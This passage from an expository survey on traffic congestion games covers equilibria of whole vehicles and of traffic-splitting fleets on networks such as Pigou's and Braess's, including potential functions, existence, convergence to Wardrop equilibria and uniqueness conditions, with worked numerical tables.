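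*Approximate Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games* (2011) describes games in which, from almost every starting point, any sequence of improving switches that reaches an equilibrium is exponentially long. Traffic may become reasonably efficient much sooner. In *Sink Equilibria and Convergence* (2005), Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta let randomly chosen drivers move one at a time to their best route. With linear travel times, the expected total time is within a constant factor of the least possible after a fairly small number of moves.

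### Two equilibria on Pigou's roads

Suppose n vehicles choose between Pigou's two roads. Road A takes k/n hours when k vehicles use it, and road B always takes one hour. A driver on A never gains by switching to B, since k/n is at most 1. A driver on B gains by switching to A if (k + 1)/n is less than 1. At equilibrium, therefore, k is either n or n − 1.

At k = n − 1, the vehicle on B needs an hour and the others need (n − 1)/n. The times on the two roads differ, which Wardrop's condition forbids, but the driver on B cannot gain, because A would take a full hour with that vehicle on it. The average time is 1 hour in the first equilibrium. In the second it is

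[(n − 1)·(n − 1)/n + 1]/n = 1 − 1/n + 1/n².

With four vehicles, R and the average time are as follows:

| Vehicles on A | Time on A | R | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 3.25 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 2.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 2.50 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.50 | 1.00 |

R has two minima because the last step leaves it unchanged. A vehicle that takes that step gains nothing and slows the three others. With two vehicles, the better equilibrium puts one on each road and is the system optimum. With a thousand vehicles, the average times in the two equilibria are 1 hour and 0.999 hours.

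With whole vehicles, the change in R when one vehicle switches roads replaces the slope of Φ in the first-order conditions. Vehicles on two parallel roads are in equilibrium when moving any one of them to the other road would not lower R. If travel times never fall as traffic grows, then as vehicles move one by one from the first road to the second, the change in R never decreases from one move to the next, so every equilibrium is a global minimum of R. Two parallel roads can then have several equilibria only if some driver could switch roads without changing their travel time.

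### Switches that need two drivers

In larger networks, equilibria can differ even when every travel time strictly rises with traffic. Altman and Touati (2015), in *Load Balancing Congestion Games and their Asymptotic Behavior*, study two computing centres, A and B, that receive equal numbers of jobs. A job can run where it arrives or cross a cable to run at the other centre. The network has three links: processing at A, processing at B and the cable, on which jobs in both directions delay each other. Each job belongs to a different user, who chooses its route.

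Suppose ten jobs arrive at each centre. A centre takes 4 seconds for each job it handles, and the cable takes 1 second for each job on it. If the same number of jobs goes each way over the cable, each centre still handles ten:

| Jobs sent each way | Time at each centre | Time on the cable | Total for a job that is sent | Its time if it stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 2 | 42 | 44 |
| 2 | 40 | 4 | 44 | 44 |
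| 3 | 40 | 6 | 46 | 44 |

Sending no jobs is an equilibrium, since a job sent alone would take 45 seconds instead of 40. Sending one or two jobs each way is also an equilibrium. If one job from each side stayed at home instead, both would save the time spent on the cable, and neither centre would be busier. But if only one user kept a job at home, that centre would have an eleventh job, which would add 4 seconds, more than the cable time saved.

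If p jobs go from A to B and q from B to A, Rosenthal's potential is, apart from a constant,

R = (p + q)(p + q + 1)/2 + 4(p − q)².

R is 0 when no jobs are sent, 3 when one job is sent each way, and 5 when one job is sent in one direction only. One job each way is a local minimum because switching either job alone raises R to 5, although switching both lowers it to 0. R is convex, but, as Altman and Touati explain, the set of choices is not, so a local minimum need not be global. The straight path from p = q = 1 to p = q = 0 passes through fractions of a job, which are not allowed.

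In general, if each job adds a/N to the time on the cable and b/N to the time at a centre, with N jobs arriving at each centre, the equilibria are the arrangements with p = q ≤ b/(2a). For large N the number of equilibria does not depend on N. The total time in the worst equilibrium exceeds the least possible by a fraction b/(2aN²), which is 2 per cent in the example and tends to zero as N grows. If the jobs were infinitesimal, the only equilibrium would be the one in which none are sent, because a job kept at its own centre would not slow that centre and would avoid the time on the cable.

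Roughgarden gives an example with a much wider gap. Three towns U, V and W are joined by one-way roads. Roads U–V, U–W, V–W and W–V each take x hours when x vehicles use them, and roads V–U and W–U take no time. One vehicle makes each of four trips: U to V, U to W, V to W and W to V. If all go direct, each needs one hour, and this is an equilibrium. If all go through the third town, the first two vehicles need three hours each and the last two need two each. No vehicle can shorten its trip by switching alone, so this is also an equilibrium, with a total of ten hours instead of four.

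With linear travel times, the ratio of 5/2 is the largest possible price of anarchy for equal vehicles. The limit is about 2.618 for vehicles of different sizes and 4/3 for infinitesimal travellers. In every equilibrium of this network, infinitesimal travellers need four hours in total.

### Vehicles of different sizes

Let a car count as one unit of traffic and a lorry as two. Rosenthal's sum adds up the time on the link as each vehicle enters, and the order of entry now matters. If the car enters first, the times are t(1) and t(3), and weighting each by the size of the vehicle gives t(1) + 2t(3). If the lorry enters first, the times are t(2) and t(3), and the weighted total is 2t(2) + t(3). The weighted totals are equal only if t(1) + t(3) = 2t(2), meaning that the three times lie on a straight line.

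Without a potential, a pure equilibrium may not exist. According to Milchtaich, Libman and Orda gave the first example for a network in 2001. Fotakis, Kontogiannis and Spirakis, in *Selfish unsplittable flows*, and Goemans and colleagues published versions of it in 2005. The example of Goemans and colleagues, which Roughgarden also presents, is Braess's network with a direct road from A to D. The travel times in minutes, at a load of x, are:

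- A–B: 3x², and B–D: x² + 44
- A–C: x + 33, and C–D: 13x
- B–C: 6x²
- A–D: 47x.

One car and one lorry travel from A to D. Each cell below gives the car's time and then the lorry's, with the car's route on the left and the lorry's along the top:

| | A–D | A–B–D | A–C–D | A–B–C–D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–D | 141, 141 | 47, 60 | 47, 61 | 47, 62 |
| A–B–D | 48, 94 | 80, 80 | 48, 61 | 72, 77 |
| A–C–D | 47, 94 | 47, 60 | 75, 75 | 73, 75 |
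| A–B–C–D | 22, 94 | 46, 75 | 48, 74 | 120, 120 |

The car starts on the direct road and the lorry on A–B–D. The car moves to A–B–C–D, which takes 46 minutes instead of 47. Sharing A–B with the car raises the lorry's time to 75, so the lorry moves to A–C–D, which takes 74. The two vehicles now share C–D, which raises the car's time to 48, so the car returns to the direct road, which takes 47. With the car gone, the lorry needs 61 on A–C–D, so it returns to A–B–D, which takes 60, and both vehicles are back on their original routes.

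No other arrangement is an equilibrium either. The car's best route is A–B–C–D if the lorry takes A–D or A–B–D, and A–D otherwise. The lorry's best route is A–C–D when the car takes A–B–C–D, and A–B–D when the car takes A–D. In both cases, once the lorry takes its best route, the car does better by switching to the other of its two routes.

The game does have a mixed equilibrium, in which the car takes the direct road or A–B–C–D with equal probability and the lorry takes A–B–D or A–C–D with equal probability. The expected travel time is 47 minutes on either of the car's routes and 67.5 minutes on either of the lorry's.

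Goemans and colleagues consider such randomising unrealistic in many games and propose a sink equilibrium instead. This is a set of arrangements from which players who keep switching to their best routes can reach every arrangement in the set but none outside it. Every finite game has one. Here it consists of the four arrangements in the cycle. If the next driver to reconsider is chosen at random, each arrangement occurs a quarter of the time, so the long-run averages are again 47 and 67.5 minutes.

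### Travel times that guarantee an equilibrium

For linear travel times, t(x) = αx + β, the order in which vehicles enter a link does not affect the sum, whatever their sizes. We can therefore treat a vehicle that switches as the last to enter each link, and Rosenthal's argument still applies. The sum changes by the vehicle's size times its change in travel time, so a pure equilibrium exists for vehicles of any sizes, as Fotakis and colleagues proved.

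A similar argument works if every link has travel time a·e^(φx) + b with the same rate φ. The weight of a vehicle of size u is then 1 − e^(−φu) instead of u. When two vehicles of sizes u and v enter a link with load x, the exponential parts of their weighted times add up to a(e^(φ(x+u+v)) − e^(φx)), whichever enters first. The rate must be the same on all links because each vehicle needs the same weight on every link.

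Harks and Klimm (2012) proved in *On the Existence of Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games* that a set of continuous travel-time functions guarantees a pure equilibrium in every game with three or more vehicles only if the functions are all linear or all exponential with a common rate. Many games with other travel-time functions may still have a pure equilibrium.

With two vehicles the condition is weaker. Every travel-time function must be monotonic, and any two that are not constant must be rescaled and shifted copies of each other. The car and the lorry have no equilibrium because some of their roads have linear travel times and others quadratic ones. Bureau of Public Roads functions are all rescaled and shifted copies of x⁴, so with them two vehicles always have an equilibrium, but three may not.

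On parallel roads, an equilibrium exists for vehicles of any sizes if travel times never fall as traffic grows. Suppose a driver moves from a road that takes T minutes to one that takes less than T even after the move. Drivers who needed more than T are on neither road, so their times don't change. Drivers who needed less than T still do, and the driver who moved joins them, so fewer drivers need exactly T. If we list everyone's times from longest to shortest, each switch therefore lowers the first entry that changes. No list can recur, and there are finitely many ways to assign vehicles to roads, so the switches end at an equilibrium.

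*Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games with Complementarities and Beyond* (Takazawa, 2024) describes an extension by Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking to games where each player picks several resources, provided the options form the bases of a matroid. Roughly, this means a player can get from any option to any other by swapping one resource at a time, as when choosing any two servers out of five. Routes rarely have this property, because changing one link usually means changing others.

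For other networks and travel times, even deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Many games come close to having one. In the lorry example, neither driver can save more than one minute in any arrangement in the cycle. *Existence and Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games* (2020) reports that if travel times are polynomials of degree d, there is always an arrangement in which nobody can cut their time by more than a factor of d. In some two-player games, however, every arrangement lets someone cut their time by a factor of more than about 1.15.

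### Many small vehicles

In *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games*, Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues (2020) proved a convergence result for whole vehicles, whereas Haurie and Marcotte's result from the first section concerns players who may split their traffic. They take a fixed network with continuous, nondecreasing travel times and let the number of vehicles grow while the size of the largest shrinks to zero and the demand for each trip approaches a fixed amount. The vehicles may differ in size, and the equilibria may be mixed, so the result also covers games without a pure equilibrium.

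If the travel time on every link strictly increases with flow, the link flows converge to the unique Wardrop flows, whichever equilibrium the vehicles are in at each stage. If some travel times are constant over a range of flows, every limit of the equilibria is a Wardrop equilibrium. Flows in a mixed equilibrium are random, so they converge in distribution, which here means that the probability that a link's flow differs from its limit by more than any given amount tends to zero.

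The proof has two steps. Let w be the size of the largest vehicle and d the total demand. A vehicle of size u adds at most u²/4 to the variance of a link's flow, so the variance is at most wd/4, which vanishes as w shrinks. A driver's own vehicle changes a link's flow by at most w, so the travel times the driver compares approach those at the limiting flows. In the limit, the condition that nobody gains by switching becomes Wardrop's condition.

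The continuity assumption is necessary. When n vehicles (n even) use the two roads where the travel time on road 1 jumps to three hours at half the traffic, n/2 − 1 of them take road 1 at equilibrium. As n grows, the flow on road 1 approaches 1/2, where Wardrop's condition fails.

The speed of convergence depends on the slopes of the travel times. If all slopes lie between two positive bounds and do not change too abruptly, the root-mean-square difference between a link's flow and its Wardrop flow is at most θ√w. The constant θ grows with the demand, the number of links on a route and the ratio of the steepest slope to the flattest. To halve the bound, the vehicles must be a quarter of the size.

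For two parallel roads that each take x hours at flow x, with a demand of 1, θ is about 1.9. With a thousand equal vehicles, the bound is about 6 per cent of the demand. It is an equilibrium for every driver to choose a road by tossing a coin. The actual difference is then √w/2, or 1.6 per cent, so the error can shrink as slowly as √w. In a pure equilibrium, 500 vehicles take each road and the error is zero. The bound does not cover Pigou's roads, because the travel time on B is constant, but their equilibria differ from the Wardrop flow by at most one vehicle.

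Nearly flat roads can make the difference much larger than one vehicle. In an example from Cominetti and colleagues, two trips end at the same place. Each has a private road and an access road to a shared one, and these take f/100 minutes when they carry f vehicles. The shared road takes as many minutes as it carries vehicles. With their formulas, we can set the demands at 2,650 vehicles for trip 1 and 2,703 for trip 2:

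| | Trip 1 on the shared road | Trip 2 on the shared road |
|---|---|---|
| Wardrop equilibrium | 0 | 26.5 |
| An equilibrium of whole vehicles | 25 | 1 |

In the second row, a trip 2 driver on the private road needs 27.02 minutes, while drivers on the shared route need about 26. If the driver switched, the extra vehicle would slow the shared road by a minute, so the trip would still take 27.02 minutes. Travel times on the private and access roads rise so little with traffic that they hardly affect which trip fills the shared road, and the driver's own effect on the shared road outweighs them. If we kept the demands and divided the traffic into ever smaller vehicles, the discrepancy would disappear.

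Cominetti and colleagues also prove that the total times in the best and worst equilibria both converge to the Wardrop total, so the price of anarchy converges as well. For example, suppose n vehicles use a version of Braess's network in which each narrow street takes k/n hours when k vehicles use it, each highway takes an hour and the middle link takes no time. At equilibrium, at most one vehicle uses each outer route, and the average trip takes between 2 − 2/n + 2/n² and 2 hours. With two vehicles, the better equilibrium is optimal, with an average trip of an hour and a half, so the middle link need not make trips longer. With many vehicles, the average trip takes about two hours in every equilibrium.

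Traffic counts on the same road at the same hour vary from day to day, so Cominetti and colleagues consider a second limit. Vehicles keep their size, but each is on the road in a given short interval with only a small probability. The number of vehicles on a link then approaches a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of many independent rare events. The mean x of this distribution is a Wardrop flow for a modified travel time, the expected value of t(1 + X), where X is a Poisson count with mean x and the 1 is the driver's own vehicle. To illustrate, they plot ten-minute counts from a Dublin road on Thursday mornings over two years against Poisson curves with the same means.

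## Fleets that split their traffic

A parcel company with 300 vans can split them among several routes, and it gains nothing from sending each van down the quickest road if its vans then delay one another. Klimm and Warode (2020), in *Complexity and Parametric Computation of Equilibria in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games*, expect navigation services, ride-sharing platforms and makers of driverless cars to control large shares of road traffic. They also report that Netflix and YouTube each accounted for about 15 per cent of the world's downstream internet traffic. These players are large, like the lorries of the previous section, but they can divide their traffic in any proportions. Suppose that each of n fleets has its own demand and minimises the total travel time of its own vehicles.

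### The fleet's first-order condition

Let xᵢ be fleet i's flow on a link and x the link's total flow. The fleet's vehicles spend xᵢ · t(x) on the link, and this total grows with the fleet's own flow at the rate

t(x) + xᵢ · t′(x).

The fleet's marginal time is t(x) + xᵢ · t′(x). The first term is an extra vehicle's own travel time, and the second is the delay it causes the fleet's other vehicles. A system planner would count the delay to all x vehicles, while an infinitesimal traveller would count none of it.

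Given the flows of the other fleets, fleet i minimises its own total time. The first-order condition is that if the fleet uses a route, no other route for the same trip has a smaller marginal time. This condition is sufficient as well as necessary if travel times are nondecreasing and convex, because the fleet's total time is then convex in its own flows.

Suppose n equal fleets share a demand of 1 on Pigou's roads. Road B always takes an hour, so every fleet's marginal time there is 1. On road A it is x + xᵢ, where x is the total flow on A and xᵢ is fleet i's flow. A fleet that uses both roads therefore chooses xᵢ so that x + xᵢ = 1. Every fleet then has the same flow on A, x/n, so x = n/(n + 1).

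| Fleets | Flow on A | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Infinitesimal travellers | 1 | 1.00 |

A single fleet produces the system optimum, and many fleets come close to the Wardrop equilibrium. With two fleets, A takes 40 minutes and B takes an hour, but neither fleet gains by moving more vehicles to A. Switching one vehicle an hour from B to A would save that vehicle 20 minutes, but it would delay each of the fleet's 333 vehicles an hour already on A by 3.6 seconds, a total of 20 minutes.

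When the fleets differ in size, the largest does most to relieve congestion. If one fleet has nine tenths of the traffic and the other has one tenth, the small fleet sends all its vehicles down road A and the large one divides its vehicles equally between the roads. Road A then takes 33 minutes, so the small fleet's vehicles average 33 minutes and the large fleet's average 46.5.

### Existence, and why a potential is usually missing

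The car and the lorry of the previous section have no pure equilibrium on Braess's network with a direct road. An equilibrium would exist if each could split its load among routes. The ways of dividing a fleet's traffic form a convex, closed and bounded set, and the fleet's total time is continuous, and convex in its own division. For any divisions by the other fleets, the fleet's best divisions therefore form a non-empty convex set, and Kakutani's theorem gives a combination in which every fleet's division is a best reply to the others. *Routing Game on Parallel Networks* (Jacquot and Wan, 2018) cites a general version of this existence result, which J. B. Rosen proved in 1965.

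A potential would have to change by exactly as much as a fleet's total time whenever that fleet divides its traffic differently. On most roads this is impossible because, as with the car and the lorry, the total change depends on the order in which the fleets join. Adding a second road with a constant travel time doesn't help, since leaving it saves the same time in either order. Two parallel roads may therefore have no potential for fleets, although they always have one for infinitesimal travellers.

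Straight-line travel times, t(x) = αx + β, are again an exception. The cross-effects between fleets i and j are t′ + xᵢt″ and t′ + xⱼt″, and these agree for all flows only if t″ = 0. For straight lines the potential is the sum over links of

α(x² + Σᵢ xᵢ²)/2 + βx.

With one fleet, this function is total travel time, and with very many tiny fleets it approaches Beckmann's Φ. The function is convex, so convex programming finds an equilibrium, a result that Klimm and Warode credit to Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses.

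This works only if all fleets experience the same travel time on a link. If each fleet has its own straight-line travel-time function, Klimm and Warode prove that computing an equilibrium is PPAD-complete, even for two fleets on a network that can be drawn without crossings. The problem is therefore as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general two-player game, for which nobody knows an efficient method.

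### Equal fleets on the same trip

If n fleets have the same demand, origin and destination, the problem reduces to Beckmann's program on any network. In equilibrium, fleet i cannot gain by moving towards fleet j's division, nor fleet j by moving towards fleet i's. Adding the two first-order conditions cancels the terms in t(x) and leaves

−Σₐ tₐ′ · (xᵢ − xⱼ)² ≥ 0,

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the two fleets' flows on link a. So the fleets have equal flows on every link whose travel time is rising. Each fleet's flow is then x/n, and its marginal time is t(x) + x · t′(x)/n. This depends only on the link's total flow, so we can treat it as the travel time of an ordinary link. The area under it is

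(1 − 1/n) · Φₐ(x) + (1/n) · x · t(x).

The fleets therefore minimise a weighted average of Φ and total travel time, with weight 1/n on total travel time. If travel times are convex and strictly increasing, this average is strictly convex, so the equilibrium is unique. Bhaskar, Fleischer and colleagues credit the uniqueness result for identical fleets to Ariel Orda, Raphael Rom and Nahum Shimkin in *Equilibria of Atomic Flow Games are not Unique*.

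In Braess's network, with a demand of 6, the formula shows how many fleets it takes to produce the paradox:

| Equal fleets | Flow on the middle route | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0 | 83.0 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 84.3 |
| 10 | 1.44 | 88.6 |
| Infinitesimal travellers | 2 | 92.0 |

Two fleets are enough competition to make Pigou's roads inefficient, but in Braess's network they leave the harmful link empty.

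### Many small fleets

In 1985, Haurie and Marcotte proved a theorem on convergence to the Wardrop equilibrium. According to Jacquot and Wan, Haurie and Marcotte replaced each fleet with a growing number of smaller, equal fleets carrying the same total traffic, and showed that the variational inequalities for the fleets converge to the one for infinitesimal travellers.

The inequality also shows how fast this happens. Let w be the size of the largest fleet, d the total demand and Kₐ the steepest slope of link a's travel time. Take an equilibrium with link flows f and any other feasible flow g, and share g among the fleets on each trip in proportion to their demands. Each fleet's first-order condition has the terms of the Wardrop inequality plus an extra term t′ · xᵢ(gᵢ − xᵢ) on each link. This extra term is at most Kₐgᵢ²/4, and the squares of the fleets' demands add up to at most wd. Adding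 the conditions over all fleets gives

t(f)·(g − f) ≥ −(wd/4) · Σₐ Kₐ.

As the size of the largest fleet goes to zero, so does the right-hand side of the inequality, so any limit of the equilibria satisfies Wardrop's condition. On Pigou's roads with n equal fleets, the inequality implies that the flow on A is within 1/(2√n) of the Wardrop flow. With a hundred fleets, the bound is 5 per cent of the demand and the actual difference is 1 per cent.

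The argument applies to every equilibrium, so the fleets' equilibrium need not be unique. Jacquot and Wan use it to give explicit bounds on parallel links for a continuum of travellers who all differ in their preferences and available choices. Computing a Wardrop equilibrium directly is hard in that case, but a game with finitely many fleets approximates it to any precision.

### Uniqueness on parallel links

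Orda, Rom and Shimkin proved in 1993 that fleets on parallel links have a unique equilibrium if travel times are convex and strictly increase with flow. Suppose two equilibria f and g differ in the total flow on some link. As with classes of travellers on parallel roads, at least one fleet must send more traffic in g than in f over the links whose total flow is larger in g. In g, that fleet therefore sends more on some link p in this group and, because its demand is fixed, less on some link q outside it.

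The fleet's own flow on p and the total flow on p are both larger in g than in f, so its marginal time on p is larger in g. Its own flow on q is smaller in g and the total flow on q is no larger, so its marginal time on q is smaller in g. Since the fleet used q in f, q's marginal time was no greater than p's in f. In g, q's marginal time is therefore smaller than p's, yet the fleet uses p, which is impossible at equilibrium. If the totals agree on every link but some fleet divides its traffic differently, the same contradiction follows for any link that it uses more and any link that it uses less. The proof compares marginal times for one fleet at a time, so each fleet can have its own travel-time functions.

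On networks, Bhaskar and colleagues replace the pair of links with a loop. When a fleet in Braess's network moves traffic from the route through B to the route through C, it adds traffic to A–C and C–D and removes it from A–B and B–D. These four links form a loop. The loop is an agreeing cycle if, on each of its links, the total flow changes in the same direction as the fleet's own flow or does not change.

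An agreeing cycle leads to the same contradiction as the pair of links. From f to g, the fleet's marginal time strictly rises on the links it joined and strictly falls on those it left. In f, the links it left had a total marginal time no greater than the links it joined, since otherwise the fleet would already have moved some traffic round the loop. The total must therefore be strictly smaller on the links it left in g, but then the fleet would move some traffic back, so g is not an equilibrium. Two different equilibria can therefore never have an agreeing cycle between them, and a network in which every pattern of changes contains one has a unique equilibrium.

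### Which networks guarantee a unique equilibrium

Richman and Shimkin proved that, when all fleets share one origin and destination, the equilibrium is guaranteed to be unique on exactly the nearly parallel networks and chains of them. Milchtaich had found the same networks for classes of infinitesimal travellers. In Richman and Shimkin's examples of several equilibria, each fleet has its own travel time on each link. In 2009, Bhaskar and colleagues settled an open question by showing that several equilibria can also occur when all fleets share the same travel times.

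They also identified the networks responsible. Ignoring the directions of links, they found:

- Two fleets, even on different trips, always have a unique equilibrium if and only if the network does not contain four connected groups of nodes with a link between every two of them.
- Any number of fleets always have a unique equilibrium if and only if the network consists of bundles of separate routes between two hubs, with the bundles joined to each other only at single nodes.

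When there are only two types of fleet, meaning two sizes with the same origin and destination, the equilibrium is also unique on every network made of roads in series and in parallel. With three types, such a network may have more than one equilibrium. The counterexample has 198 small fleets and two large ones on Milchtaich's network, which consists of two parallel roads followed by two more, with a bypass around all four.

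The two-fleet example uses Braess's network with a direct road from A to D. One fleet has a flow of 1,425.4 and the other 285.4. These are the route flows:

| | Equilibrium 1 | Equilibrium 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Large fleet, each outer route | 500 | 504 |
| Large fleet, direct road | 425.4 | 417.4 |
| Small fleet, middle route | 100 | 95 |
| Small fleet, direct road | 185.4 | 190.4 |

The travel time on each narrow street has a sharp bend at a flow of 599.3, rising by 0.17 per extra unit of flow below that point and by 0.55 above it. The total flow on each narrow street is 600 in equilibrium 1 and 599 in equilibrium 2, so the two equilibria lie on opposite sides of the bend. The direct road has a similar bend. A tiny change in traffic across a bend therefore sharply changes how much each fleet delays itself. The large fleet's marginal time is 1,360 in equilibrium 1 and 1,170 in equilibrium 2,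 although no link's travel time differs by more than 0.3 per cent. A traffic planner would hardly notice the difference between these equilibria, but the example shows that the equilibrium need not be unique.

### How sharply may travel times bend?

Gentler curves restore uniqueness on every network. Eitan Altman and colleagues proved this in 2002 for fleets whose travel times are polynomials of degree at most three. Harks (2026), in *Monotonicity, Uniqueness and Frank-Wolfe Dynamics in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games*, a paper of July 2026, found the exact limit. Take a set of smooth travel-time functions that is closed under scaling and adding constants, so that if it contains t, it also contains αt + β for every positive α and every β. The functions are nondecreasing, and x · t(x) is convex. Then every game with n fleets has a unique equilibrium if and only if all the functions satisfy

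x · t″(x) ≤ (2 + 4/(n − 1)) · t′(x)

and t(x) + x · t′(x) strictly increases.

The ratio x · t″/t′ measures how much the slope steepens, in per cent, when flow grows by 1 per cent. For t = αxᵈ + β it is always d − 1, so the condition becomes d ≤ 3 + 4/(n − 1):

| Fleets | Limit on x · t″/t′ | Highest power allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Any number | 2 | 3 |

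The Bureau of Public Roads formula has power 4, so the equilibrium is always unique with up to five fleets but may not be with six or more. Harks's counterexamples include networks that have no circular routes and a positive travel time on every link. For power 4, every link in these networks fits the Bureau of Public Roads formula with suitable free-flow times and capacities. Six fleets can therefore have more than one equilibrium on a network where every road follows the planners' standard formula.

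The free constant in αt + β matters because it allows a road to have a positive travel time when empty. Bhaskar and colleagues list pure powers of the same degree as a case with a unique equilibrium, but those travel times are zero on an empty road.

Harks's condition comes from the monotonicity argument for roads that delay each other, with marginal times in place of travel times. Suppose the fleets' flows on one link change by small amounts u₁, …, uₙ, which add up to σ. Fleet i's marginal time changes by t′σ + t′uᵢ + xᵢt″σ. Multiplying this by uᵢ and adding over the fleets gives

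t′ · (σ² + Σᵢ uᵢ²) + t″ · σ · Σᵢ xᵢuᵢ.

These are the entries of the marginal times' Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each fleet's marginal time with respect to each fleet's flow. If the expression is never negative, marginal times are monotone. The condition that t + x · t′ strictly increases then makes them strictly monotone, which rules out a second equilibrium.

The expression can be negative only if fleets with a lot of traffic on the link reduce it while the total grows. The worst case is a link on which one fleet has all the traffic, x. Scale the changes so that the total grows by 1. The fleet removes r, and the other n − 1 fleets add (1 + r)/(n − 1) each. The expression is then

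t′ · [1 + r² + (1 + r)²/(n − 1)] − r · x · t″.

Dividing by r shows that it is non-negative if x · t″ is at most [(r + 1/r) + (r + 1/r + 2)/(n − 1)] · t′. Since r + 1/r is smallest at r = 1, where it equals 2, the bound there becomes (2 + 4/(n − 1)) · t′. The bound is tighter with more fleets because the newcomers split the same increase into smaller pieces, which makes the sum of squares smaller.

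The inequality also applies to queues, where it can be checked separately for each link and each flow. If a link with capacity c has delay 1/(c − x), then x · t″/t′ = 2x/(c − x), and the inequality holds while the flow is at most (n + 1)/(2n) of capacity. This limit is three quarters of capacity for two fleets and approaches half as the number of fleets grows. Richman and Shimkin had noted that a general uniqueness condition of Rosen's fails for such links under heavy congestion.

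### Three companies on a triangle

Suppose three data centres form a triangle, with one cable along each side that carries traffic in both directions. Three companies each send a flow of 1 between a different pair of centres. Each company can split its flow between the direct cable and the route through the third centre, which uses the other two companies' direct cables. *Uniqueness of Equilibria in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games* (Harks and Timmermans, 2018) shows that three companies on a triangle of this kind can have several equilibria.

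Suppose every cable takes 5.1 + x⁶ milliseconds. The power 6 exceeds the limit of 5 for three fleets. If each company sends a flow w the long way, the total on each cable is 1 + w. The following three values of w are equilibria:

| Flow sent the long way | Time on each cable | Marginal time, direct | Marginal time, long way | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.10 | 12.1 | 12.2 | 6.10 |
| 0.020 | 6.22 | 12.7 | 12.7 | 6.35 |
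| 0.083 | 6.71 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 7.27 |

In the equilibrium with w = 0.083, each company's traffic takes 19 per cent longer than if all three went direct. Each company sends some traffic the long way to relieve its own cable, but the others' detours put traffic back on it. Infinitesimal travellers would all go direct, since the long way takes twice as long.

The middle equilibrium also shows why violating the inequality produces more than one equilibrium. The marginal time on the long way minus the marginal time on the direct cable is positive at w = 0, falls through zero at 0.020 and rises through zero at 0.083. It is also positive at w = 1, so wherever it falls through zero, it must rise through zero later. For any function that breaks the inequality, Harks builds a game with an equilibrium where the incentives fall through zero in this way. He then uses Brouwer's degree, which counts such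 crossings in any number of dimensions, to prove that another equilibrium exists. Klimm and Warode found a related pattern with straight-line times, where the number of equilibria is odd for almost all constants and demands, even when each fleet has its own lines.

Harks also studies fleets that drift towards the split that would minimize their total time, calculated at current marginal times, plus a small penalty for concentrating traffic. If the inequality holds, this drift settles down in every game. If a function violates it, some game has a resting point that nearby flows move away from. On parallel links, a resting point at which every fleet uses every link attracts nearby flows whether or not the inequality holds.

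### Why the Wardrop limit is still unique

With many fleets, the equilibrium is guaranteed to be unique only for travel times up to power 3, but Wardrop link flows are unique for any strictly increasing travel times. These facts are compatible because a game with many fleets may still have a few large ones. Harks's condition must cover every game with n fleets, including those in which one company dominates each link. Adding a tiny fleet to a game with several equilibria can leave them all in place, so the condition can only get stricter as n grows.

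The Wardrop limit, in contrast, requires the largest fleet to shrink. If small fleets have several equilibria, the bound in the convergence proof holds for each one, so they all approach the same link flows. In the triangle, splitting each company into two independent halves is enough to leave only one equilibrium. The power is still 6, but all six fleets send all their traffic direct.

### Choosing resources instead of routes

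Harks's July theorem holds on any network but restricts the travel-time curves. *Uniqueness, Proximity, and Scaling in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games* (Harks, November 2026) restricts the fleets' choices instead. It shows that there is exactly one equilibrium for any convex, strictly increasing travel times, even if they differ between fleets, however many fleets there are and however steep the curves.

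The choices must form a polymatroid. Each fleet places a fixed total load on a set of resources, such as servers or warehouses, and every group of resources has a cap on the load the fleet may place there. Enlarging a group never lowers its cap, and adding a resource to a large group raises the cap by no more than adding it to a smaller group within it. Parallel links are the simplest case, because every group has the same cap, the fleet's whole demand. Harks and Timmermans give the example of firms that store goods from several areas in warehouses, each of which serves only some of the areas. The choices also form a polymatroid when a company spreads its data over different trees of cables, each connecting all its offices.

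The uniqueness proof is the one for parallel links, with one extra step. Given two equilibria, it again finds a fleet that has more load in one of them than in the other on the resources whose total load is larger there. On parallel links, the fleet can move traffic directly from one link to another. With caps, Harks needs a shift of load that is possible in the first equilibrium and whose reverse is possible in the second. The shift must add load only where the fleet's own flow and the total both rise from the first equilibrium to the second, and remove load only where the fleet's flow falls and the total doesn't rise.

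Such a shift always exists in a polymatroid, but it may involve several resources at once. Suppose four offices 1, 2, 3 and 4 have a cable between every pair. One tree uses the cables 12, 13 and 24, and another uses 14, 23 and 34. Suppose the proof requires the fleet to replace 13 or 24 in the first tree with 14 or 23 from the second. Swapping a single pair of cables always breaks one of the trees, but swapping both pairs together leaves two trees. Harks and Timmermans had proved uniqueness for choices in which single swaps are enough, and left the general case open.

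Routes usually lack this structure, so the theorem does not cover the triangle. Harks and Timmermans also proved a partial converse. If there are at least three fleets and no fleet's set of options has the matroid structure, relabelling the resources can produce a game with several equilibria.

When travel times are straight-line functions of load with positive slopes, Harks's November paper also gives an efficient algorithm for computing the exact equilibrium. It moves load in large packets until no fleet can gain by moving another packet, then halves the packet size and repeats.

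### Fleets among infinitesimal travellers

Roads carry delivery fleets and private drivers together. In a mixed equilibrium, each fleet satisfies its condition on marginal times, and the infinitesimal travellers satisfy Wardrop's condition on travel times. Richman and Shimkin combine the two by treating each class of infinitesimal travellers as a fleet with an artificial objective. If the class has flow xᵢ on a link with total flow x, its cost there is the area under the travel-time curve between x − xᵢ and x, so its marginal time is t(x). With a single class and no real fleets, the class's minimization problem is Beckmann's program.

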